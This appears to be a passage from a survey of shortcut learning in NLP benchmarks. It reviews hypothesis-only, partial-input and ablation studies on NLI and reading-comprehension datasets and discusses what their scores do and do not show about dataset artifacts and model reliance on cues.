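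DIIN must be using the premise a good deal, because it got 72.7% of the Hard items right, and a model that relied on exactly the same cues as fastText would get them all wrong. That figure may also understate DIIN's accuracy on items without cues. The Hard subset includes items whose cue points to the wrong label, such as an entailed hypothesis that contains "no", and a model that gives the cue even a little weight will do worse on those than on items with no cue. Wrongly labelled items probably collect in the Hard subset too, because a cue that fits the true label will not match the recorded one. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports an even wider gap for InferSent, a neural network that encodes each sentence separately. InferSent scored over 95% on easy items and under 60% on hard ones that go against the cues.

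Hard items can also contain cues of their own, as Gururangan and colleagues explain using the word "no". Because fastText uses "no" as a cue for contradiction, the contradictions that contain it end up in the Easy subset. The Hard items that contain "no" are then mostly neutral or entailed, so a model trained only on Hard items could learn to treat "no" as a cue that an item is not a contradiction.

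The sorting also leaves in cues that involve both sentences, because fastText was not given the premise. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that a baseline that measures only word overlap between the two sentences scored higher on Hard SNLI items. A model could therefore exploit word overlap on the items that researchers use to rule out shortcuts.

### Datasets made in other ways

For SNLI and MNLI, workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) checked whether other ways of making NLI data leave fewer cues. They trained a hypothesis-only version of InferSent on ten datasets, sorted into three groups. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In "judged" datasets, the sentence pairs came from software or existing text and people only labelled them. In "recast" datasets, software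 converted data from another language task into NLI pairs.

| Group | Dataset | Items | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Elicited | MNLI (matched, development set) | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
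| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21.1 |
| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 3.6 |
| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The baseline beat guessing on six of the ten datasets. Excluding SPR, its advantage was by far the largest on elicited data, which fits the explanation that people fall into habits when they write sentences to fit a given label. Poliak and colleagues were more cautious and saw no general trend across construction methods.

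On the four smallest datasets, the model always gave the majority label. It may have had too little data to learn any cues. There is some evidence for this. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found negation, among other features, to be highly predictive of the labels in SICK. In DPR, the hypothesis repeats the whole premise with the pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A person could judge most such sentences without the premise, so the hypotheses are informative even though the model failed on DPR.

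The gains on the recast datasets have different causes. In FN+, software produced many of the false hypotheses by swapping in a word that does not fit, as in "That is the way the system creations". Among 200 hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues read, 88% of those the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The model was therefore probably using bad grammar as a cue, although grammar has nothing to do with entailment.

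The result on SPR is harder to interpret. Its hypotheses state properties of people and things in an event, such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". The hypothesis-only model got both right and beat the best published result for models that saw the whole item (80.6%). But experts are sentient and campaigns are not, whatever the premise. The model had learned something true about the world, so the correlation is hardly spurious. Such items are still a poor test of whether a model can reason from a premise.

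Language models now write NLI data too, and they leave stronger cues than people did. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write hypotheses as SNLI's workers had, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set and tested them on both that set and the others. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own test items and 88% on GPT-4's. A simple word-counting classifier scored 64% and 82%. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same cues as the workers', but more consistently.

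Classifiers trained on one language model's data also did much better on the other models' data than on SNLI. In the models' data, "There" at the start of a hypothesis is a strong cue for entailment, which it is not in SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak suspect that the models copied it from the examples in their prompts, much as the printed example shown to SNLI's workers may have primed them.

### Questions without passages and passages without questions

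Reading comprehension models can be tested without the passage or without the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran both baselines on five popular datasets. They left the models unchanged and replaced the withheld part with uninformative text. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage and its correct answer with a random question. For the question-only test, on most datasets, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them.

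| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 10 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 10 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 | about 4 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 | about 29 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | close to 0 |

Kaushik and Lipton compared the partial-input scores mainly with those of the full model. They considered CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets because its scores fell furthest when a part was missing. But a model that was not given the question still picked the right name 38.3% of the time, about ten times the chance rate in the last column, which is calculated from the number of candidate answers. Some names are evidently more likely answers than others, whatever the question, which helps explain why Chen and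 colleagues' classifier got 6 of 25 supposedly unanswerable CNN items right. The question-only score of 25.6% is harder to explain, since numbered markers had replaced all the names.

Who-did-What excludes questions that a program could answer by picking the first or most frequent name in the passage. The passage-only model still got 52.2% right. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model had memorized facts about particular people, because this dataset, unlike CNN, leaves the names in.

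In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a story and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. When the missing word was a preposition, a model given only the question scored 56.9%, slightly more than the same model given the passage as well (55.2%). English grammar often determines which preposition fits, so the model succeeds through knowledge of the language rather than an annotation artifact, but these questions still don't test whether it has read the passage. Most of the passage mattered little for other kinds of words too. When the missing word was a name, one model scored 22.8% with just the last of the 20 sentences as its passage and 22.6% with all of them.

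The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 small tasks that software generated from templates. On two of them, the passage-only model matched the full model at 94% and 100%. On another, the question-only model reached 91%, compared with 93% for the full model.

### Story endings without the story

In the Story Cloze task, a program reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses the right ending from two options. To guard against spurious cues, the dataset's makers had the same worker write both endings for a story, so that they would not differ in personal style, and required each ending to sound sensible by itself. Nine simple baselines scored close to chance, and for about a year no published system got past 60%, so the task looked hard.

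Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a logistic regression classifier on the story endings alone. Its features were sentence length, short character sequences, and word sequences in which part-of-speech tags replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The tags removed most of the content from the word sequences and left mainly style. The classifier labeled each ending separately as right or wrong and was correct 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

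On the actual task, the classifier can compare the two endings. When it gave both the same label, Schwartz and colleagues switched the label with the lower confidence. Accuracy rose to 72.4%, only 2.3 points below the best result at the time. A neural language model that also used the stories reached 67.7%, and combining the two models raised accuracy to 75.2%, a new record.

The differences in style are small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns and exclamation marks, and more negative words such as "hates". The same person evidently writes differently when asked for an ending that does not make sense.

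The official training data contained only complete original stories and no wrong endings, so a system trained on it could not learn this difference directly. This may be why the nine earlier baselines missed the cue. Schwartz and colleagues could learn it because they trained on the development set, which has both right and wrong endings. A baseline can therefore score close to chance because its training data did not let it learn the cue.

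### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

Feng and colleagues showed with a constructed example that a dataset can be trivially easy to cheat on even when every partial-input baseline fails. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and chose the pair according to the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
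| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the combinations are equally common, a model given only the hypothesis's code word can predict the label no better than chance, since P(*y* | B) = 1/3 for every label *y*. The same holds for the premise's code word. A model given both code words can look up the label and score 100% without using any other text.

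Real cues of this kind exist, though their effect is harder to measure. Feng and colleagues gave BERT each SNLI hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, which they describe as solving 15% of the Hard items (4.5 of the remaining 29.9 points). In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". BERT correctly answers "contradiction", probably because people in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

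Their view that the extra word is useless to people, and therefore an artifact, is debatable. People usually smile for photographs, and in other items the last noun could be what the hypothesis mentions, so some of the 4.5 points may come from legitimate inference from very little information.

The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, were selected because partial-input classifiers could not reject them. BERT, which reads the full input, soon solved the benchmark easily. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the selection procedure had left other cues in the data, although BERT may simply have been better at the task.

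SQuAD's low partial-input scores do not rule out shortcuts that use both the question and the passage. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed" because models scored poorly when given only one of the two. But a model given both can still take a shortcut by matching the words of the question to a sentence in the passage.

Dataset makers still take low scores as evidence that a dataset is free of artifacts, sometimes from tests that were very unlikely to detect any. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored between 21% and 29% F1 on hypotheses alone. Its makers note that this is below the 33.3% expected by chance and conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. However, they only prompted the models, which therefore had no opportunity to learn the dataset's particular cues. An F1 below 33.3% is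 also unsurprising, because a model that always answers "neutral" gets 17% if the score is an average over three equally common labels.

*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) uses trained models, but it compares the hypothesis-only score with the full-input score and treats the large drop as proof that the benchmark has no hypothesis-only artifacts. SNLI would also pass that test, since BERT's score drops from 88.3% to 70.1% without the premise. The hypothesis-only score should instead be compared with the score expected from guessing. The models were also trained on a different dataset, so they could only have found cues that the two datasets share.

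*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a more carefully built Hebrew benchmark, HEntailment. Its makers generated hypotheses by rule and dropped six of the rules, including one that negates the verb, because a hypothesis-only classifier could tell the resulting contradictions from entailments. On balanced samples of 708 items, two hypothesis-only classifiers scored 40.7% and 42.4% on HEntailment, compared with 47.0% and 57.8% on an older Hebrew dataset. Both HEntailment scores exceed chance (one third) by more than the 3.6-point margin of error, so some weak cues remain.

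HEntailment may still have a cue that hypothesis-only tests would miss because it depends on both sentences. Each neutral item pairs a premise with a hypothesis written for a different document. Unless the documents are very similar, the two sentences will have few words in common, and a model could learn to answer "neutral" whenever the overlap is low.

### Whether full-input models ignore the missing part

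A partial-input baseline can succeed without the premise, but this doesn't show that models given the full input also ignore it. A model that can see the premise may well learn to use it. Developers who train a model against a partial-input one do so because they suspect the model would otherwise rely on the same cues and skip the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use the premise. They chose SNLI items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, so the items probably contained cues. They then changed the correct label of each item by rewriting only the premise. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the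 hypothesis. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails it.

They edited 300 SNLI items in this way, 50 for each possible change of label. They did the same with 300 items from a related task, in which a model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label and get nearly all the edited SNLI items wrong. A full-input RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data with all its cues, got the following shares right:

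| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so RoBERTa uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful partial-input baseline shows that models might ignore the context, but doesn't prove that they do.

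The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on hypotheses whose label changed from neutral to entailed. That sample was small (the 95% interval runs from 29% to 56%), but the figure is still far below the rest. Average accuracy was also well below the model's 91% on ordinary SNLI items. Ambiguous edits could explain part of this gap, since the editor and a second person agreed on the label for about 85% of the items (κ = 0.78). The rest could come from reliance on cues or from the edited premises being harder.

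Elazar and colleagues devised a test that needs no rewriting. They take items that a model has labeled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replace each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that uses the premise should switch to "neutral". They measure how often the model makes this switch.

The results varied by dataset. Models trained on RTE, a small NLI dataset with weak hypothesis-only cues, switched at least 97% of the time. Those trained on MNLI switched in only 47% to 82% of cases, and otherwise gave the same answer with an irrelevant premise as with the real one. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, models switched to "no answer" at least 97.6% of the time, although Elazar and colleagues found that partial-input models did well there too. So a weak partial-input baseline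 was usually a good sign for the full model, but a strong one was little evidence either way.

The MNLI result may exaggerate how much models ignore premises. Workers wrote each MNLI hypothesis for a specific premise, so models rarely see unrelated pairs in training and may not have learned to call them neutral. When Elazar and colleagues added unrelated pairs to the training data, the rate at which one T5 model called such pairs neutral rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, with no change in its ordinary accuracy. However, a model that relies on word overlap would also easily achieve a high rate, because random sentences have few words in common.

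The test does not settle the disagreement about SNLI, because Elazar and colleagues left that dataset out. They checked by hand 50 SNLI pairs whose premises had been randomly swapped, and only 70% were neutral. The premises are photo captions, which are so alike that a random one often contradicts the hypothesis.

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that answer from a prompt. GPT-3 switched to "neutral" on 93% of the swapped MNLI pairs when its prompt contained no worked examples, but on only 62% when it contained nine, even though the examples improved its ordinary accuracy. A few examples may be enough for a model to learn a dataset's spurious patterns, though the researchers also consider it possible that GPT-3 had memorized MNLI.

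### Answer options without the question

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can withhold the question and show only the options. Current language models can attempt this without any training on the dataset, using general knowledge and test-taking tricks. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of how the dataset was written than the success of a classifier trained on endings or hypotheses, which has to learn its cues from that dataset.

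Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). None of these is a reading-comprehension benchmark, but the method is the same. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing yields about 25%. Reasoning step by step before answering helped in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

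One of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces on ARC, half of them from correct answers, to find out how the models answered without seeing the question, and sorted the strategies into five types. In some traces, the model recalls a fact that makes an option true in general. In others, it eliminates false options, such as one in which rabbits eat mice, or notices that three of the four options are non-renewable resources. In many, it guesses what the question was and answers that. Only the fifth type, which includes choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number, is a shortcut in the usual sense. A second researcher labelled 20 of the traces and agreed on 93%.

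When a trace included a guess at the question and the model answered correctly, the guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the model answered incorrectly, the guess matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Balepur and colleagues argue that working out a missing question takes real skill, so success on partial input is not always a flaw in the model or the data. BenchMarker's rule for flagging shortcuts is based on the same argument.

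The match between good guesses at the question and correct answers does not show which came first. A model might choose an option for some other reason and then generate a question to fit it. If the option is correct, that question will often resemble the real one. The questions may also have been in the models' training data. No guess reproduced a question word for word, but a model could have memorized the gist of one.

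Balepur and colleagues checked whether the reasoning traces were informative. GPT-5 could identify the model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time. When they tampered with 42 questions, for instance by duplicating the correct option, the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. These checks show that the traces are consistent with the answers, but not that the reasoning produced them.

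Changing the options gives more direct evidence. One ARC question asks which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini incorrectly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

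## Removing words, word order or links between passages

In input ablation, researchers remove information that a particular ability needs, such as word order, rather than the whole passage or premise, and measure how accurate the model remains. If a model still answers a question correctly when the passage's words are shuffled, the question does not test whether the model can follow grammar.

*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) states the logic of removal tests formally. Let *f* be a model, *x* an item with correct answer *y*, and σ an operation that removes what a skill depends on. If *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(σ(*x*)) = *y*, then *x* is solvable without the skill. One successful model is enough to show this, but a model's failure is much weaker evidence that the item requires the skill, because another model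 might still solve the altered item without it.

Even a success can mislead, because the model may have guessed the answer or worked out what was missing. To allow for guessing, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

*R* = 100 × (perturbed − chance) / (clean − chance)

"Clean" is the accuracy on the original items and "perturbed" is the accuracy on the altered ones. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, 70% perturbed accuracy and a chance level of 33.3%, *R* is 100 × 36.7 / 56.7, or about 65. Dividing 70 by 90 would give 78%, which includes accuracy the model could get by guessing.

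### The first words of a question

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) gave BiDAF only the first few words of each SQuAD question. They scored its answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer.

| Part of the question shown | F1 on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| All of it | 77.2 |
| First four words | 44.6 |
| First two words | 25.0 |
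| First word | 14.9 |

Given only the word "When" from a question about when hackers got into Sony's e-mail system, BiDAF answered "November 2014", the only date in the passage. Such cases must be rare in SQuAD, because Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only model scored 14.8, almost the same as BiDAF with one word of the question.

On WikiHop, a dataset meant to require reading several documents, BiDAF scored 49.3 with the full question and 47.5 with only the question's first word. WikiHop's questions are database queries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", so the first word gives the type of answer. For questions like this, BiDAF was apparently choosing a likely country without using the person's name.

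Removing words from questions is informative only with a reasonably good model. On MCTest's four-option questions, one network got 34.3% right with the full question and 34.9% with only its first word. Guessing would get about 25%, so the network could barely answer the original questions, and the result is weak evidence about whether they require reading.

### Ablations matched to reading skills

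In their later study, Sugawara and colleagues matched 12 skills with 12 ablations and applied them to ten reading-comprehension datasets. They trained BERT on the original data and, for nearly all the ablations, altered only the test items.

| Change to the item | Average share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Remove content words from the passage | 51.4% |
| Shuffle all the words of the passage | 61.6% |
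| Shuffle the words within each sentence | 78.5% |
| Remove function words, such as "the" and "of" | 89.2% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 95.4% |
| Replace numbers with random ones | 97.2% |
| Remove logical words, such as "not" and "if" | 98.7% |
| Remove causal words, such as "because" | 99.6% |

These are plain ratios that don't correct for guessing, so they overstate how much accuracy remains on multiple-choice datasets. On RACE, a set of English exam questions with four options, shuffling all the words of the passage lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 51.7%. The plain ratio is 75%, but *R* is 61.

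The last two rows are also weaker evidence than they look. Removing "because" cannot affect the many answers that do not depend on a sentence containing it. A fairer test of causal reasoning would use only questions whose evidence contains a causal word.

Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in SQuAD with its part of speech and a number, using the same number wherever a word recurred in an item. "Virgin Mary", for example, became "noun7 noun8" in both question and passage. BERT, retrained on this text, still scored 61.2 F1, compared with 91.5 on the original. Without word meanings, it must have matched patterns between question and passage, a shortcut that partial-input baselines miss.

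An ablation can also add a cue to the answer. In one study, researchers kept the answers intact by cutting each sentence into pieces as long as the answer and shuffling the pieces. The answer was always a complete piece, while other phrases were often split. BERT scored 66.8 F1 when trained on shuffled sentences from HotpotQA, compared with 63.6 on normal text. It may have learned to look for the intact phrase.

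Annotators also tried to answer altered versions of 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE that BERT had originally answered correctly. Without function words, they could still answer all of the SQuAD questions and 95% of the RACE questions, so these questions are easy. They could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD questions but never needed them for the answer. When all the words of the passage were shuffled, the annotators could answer 30% of the RACE questions and BERT 75%, probably because BERT was using cues in the answer options that people do not notice.

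### Questions meant to need several passages

Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which a reader is supposed to combine. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT model that can't combine paragraphs because it reads each one separately. For each paragraph, the model proposes an answer and estimates whether the paragraph contains one. Its final answer comes from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain an answer. The model scored 67.1 F1, while the best published system at the time scored 69.8.

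One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that it was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a program can find the answer there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

Min and colleagues read 100 questions of this linked type and found that only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the other paragraphs contained no plausible wrong answer, and in 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer. Eight were simple one-step questions, and four had faulty answers. Questions that compare two things were harder to answer with such shortcuts, and the model scored near chance on those that clearly required both paragraphs.

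Replacing the eight irrelevant paragraphs with ones that tended to mislead the model lowered its score from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on such paragraphs raised the score to 60.1. The retrained model did nearly as well as before even though it still could not combine paragraphs, so the initial drop does not show that better distractors would force a model to combine them.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, scored each sentence separately. Their model found a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of WikiHop questions, compared with 5.4% and 6.5% for picking a sentence at random. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate how many questions a program could answer this way. On WikiHop, a model that saw only the question and the answer options chose correctly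 59.7% of the time, while one published system that also read the documents scored 56.0%.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduces a later dataset on which a single-paragraph BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower than on HotpotQA. The paper takes this as evidence that many of the dataset's questions require several steps. But a model that could combine paragraphs also found the answers less often than on HotpotQA, so part of the gap may exist because the new dataset is harder overall.

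Like partial-input baselines, these experiments do not show whether full-input models take the same shortcut. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test for this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* They run a trained model twice on each question, each time removing one of the two supporting paragraphs, and keep the more confident answer. If this answer is correct, the model did not need to connect the two paragraphs, because it never received them together. They call this disconnected reasoning.

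XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting information from different passages, could account for all but 17.5 of those points. It left about the same number unexplained for an older, much simpler network, so XLNet's higher score came almost entirely from questions that it could answer without making such connections.

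The test measures what XLNet can do with one paragraph missing, not necessarily what it does when it has both. People would do badly on such a test too. Min and colleagues tested people on 200 linked questions and found that they scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two supporting paragraphs was missing. These scores don't show that people ignore the second paragraph when they have it. Trivedi and colleagues add that their test penalizes a model that already knows the missing fact.

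"Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" (Trivedi et al., 2020) also makes HotpotQA harder by adding versions of each question that lack a supporting paragraph. A model gets credit only if it also recognizes which versions have too little information. This change lowered the score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning, meaning without combining information from the supporting paragraphs, from 59.8 to 40.7.

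### Shuffled sentence pairs

Word order should matter in NLI, since "the dog bit the man" does not entail "the man bit the dog". In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI pair, with no word in its original position, and gave them to models trained on normal text. RoBERTa labelled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of the pairs. Its accuracy on the original pairs was 90.6%.

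The 98.7% is less remarkable than it sounds, because a program that guesses among three labels is practically certain to be right at least once in 100 attempts. RoBERTa's accuracy across the shuffled versions is more informative. When it had labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. When it had labelled the original wrongly but got at least one shuffled version right, it was right on 38.3% of them. Together, these figures give an accuracy of about 67% on a random shuffled pair, or an *R* of roughly 59. RoBERTa was also confident in its answers, so it was not just guessing.

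Two NLI experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues conclude that people are much worse at this than RoBERTa. But they had chosen only shuffled versions that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so it scored 100% on this sample by design. RoBERTa had mislabelled half of the pairs in their original order. Based on the rates above, it would get about 55% right on random shuffled versions of such a mixture, slightly less than the better expert.

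Whether a correct answer on shuffled text indicates a shortcut depends on how much meaning the shuffling destroys. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) used a language model to search for the most probable order of a sentence's words. It found that the words of a sentence in GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI, can rarely form another sentence with a substantially different meaning. A model could therefore recover the original meaning from the words alone. Sinha and colleagues found some support for this, as RoBERTa and similar models were more often right when the shuffled words had neighbours of the usual parts of speech.

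RoBERTa could also distinguish shuffled text from normal text when trained to do so. Sinha and colleagues retrained it to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal MNLI pairs stayed at about 91%. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that even language models trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order, and that many tasks outside GLUE require word order. Models can evidently do well on MNLI without relying much on word order.

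### How much information an altered input still holds

Retraining the model on the altered items keeps their unfamiliar format from distorting the score, as it does with partial-input baselines. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses retraining to measure how much a type of model can learn about the label from a given input.

Ordinary information theory is no help here. Encrypting a text leaves its information about the label unchanged, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but BERT could no longer use that information. V-usable information counts only what a family of models *V*, such as all versions of BERT, can extract:

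*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest average of −log₂ *p*(correct label) that any model in the family can reach with an empty input, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest any of them can reach with the input *X*. Researchers estimate both values by training one model without the input and one with it, then scoring the two models on held-out items.

In a hypothetical example, suppose that three labels are equally common and that BERT gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every item. The usable information is then log₂ 3 + log₂ 0.9, or about 1.43 bits. If BERT is retrained on shuffled text and gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the usable information falls to 1.26 bits, a loss of only 12%. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word order has a limited effect on how difficult SNLI is.

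The same calculation for a single item compares the probabilities that the two trained models give to its correct label:

PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *p*(*y* | empty input)

A negative value means the input made the model less confident in the recorded label, and some of the SNLI items with the lowest values were mislabeled. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts this measure to models that answer from a prompt. *Data Checklist* (2024) turns V-usable information into a set of tests for datasets, some of which measure what one feature adds when the model already has another.

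Information that survives an ablation is not necessarily spurious. The 1.26 bits in the example could come from negation words that workers overused or from meaning that BERT reconstructed.

### Removing nouns from the input of current models

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues tested word removal on fine-tuned models in *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) and *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022). When they removed every noun from MNLI's test items, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 72.8%, an *R* of 72. When they also removed nouns from the training text, accuracy rose to 77.5%. The effect depends strongly on the task. On CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 64.0 to 17.8, where chance is 0.

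In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments with eight large language models, which answered from a prompt without training on the task. They compared MNLI with ANLI, an NLI dataset that should contain fewer cues because its writers tried to fool strong models.

| Model | *R* on MNLI without nouns | *R* on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
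| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

All the models that answer directly retained more on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

Raw accuracy would have been misleading because several models gave the same answer almost every time on damaged text. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of the MNLI items, compared with 52% on normal text, and retained only 22% of its performance by raw accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated centered accuracy where they could. They subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item, then chose the answer with the highest result. This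 removes a constant preference for one answer without using the correct labels, and it raised DeepSeek's retained performance to 49%. The necessary scores were not available for Mistral and Grok, so their figures use raw accuracy and may be too low.

Only Grok 4.7 has similar figures for both datasets, but the evidence that reasoning explains this is weak, because it is the only reasoning model in the study and labelled only 400 items per task. Sampling error in its score without nouns is enough by itself to shift the MNLI figure by about 13 points either way. The paper also states that every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral retained only about 1.6 times as much.

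### Memorization as a rival explanation

MNLI has been online since 2017, so language models may have been trained on its items and may recognize them even with the nouns removed. To look for signs of this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had Qwen predict a hidden word in each item, measured the probability two models assigned to each item's rarest words, and searched OLMo's public training data for exact 13-word sequences from the items.

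None of the checks supported memorization. Qwen guessed 29% of the hidden words in MNLI and 27–34% in ANLI, after the researchers excluded words it could copy from the other sentence. The rare-word measure was highest for two of ANLI's three parts, but only in OLMo. The search found 21% of MNLI's premises, but over 70% of the premises in those two parts of ANLI, which take their text from Wikipedia. It rarely found long hypotheses from either dataset. If familiar text made models robust, they should have been more robust on ANLI than on MNLI.

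The researchers then compared the items whose premises they had found in the training data with the remaining items. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, where about four would be expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. However, the search could detect only exact copies, and it covered the training data of OLMo 2 rather than OLMo 3. No training data was available for the other models.

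If cues explain the robustness, removing nouns should lower accuracy less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly. On MNLI, this was true for Qwen and the two OLMo models, whose accuracy fell 2 to 7.5 points less on those items than on the rest. It was not true for the other models, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell 9.2 points more on those items. The classifier was simple, so it probably missed cues in some of the remaining items.

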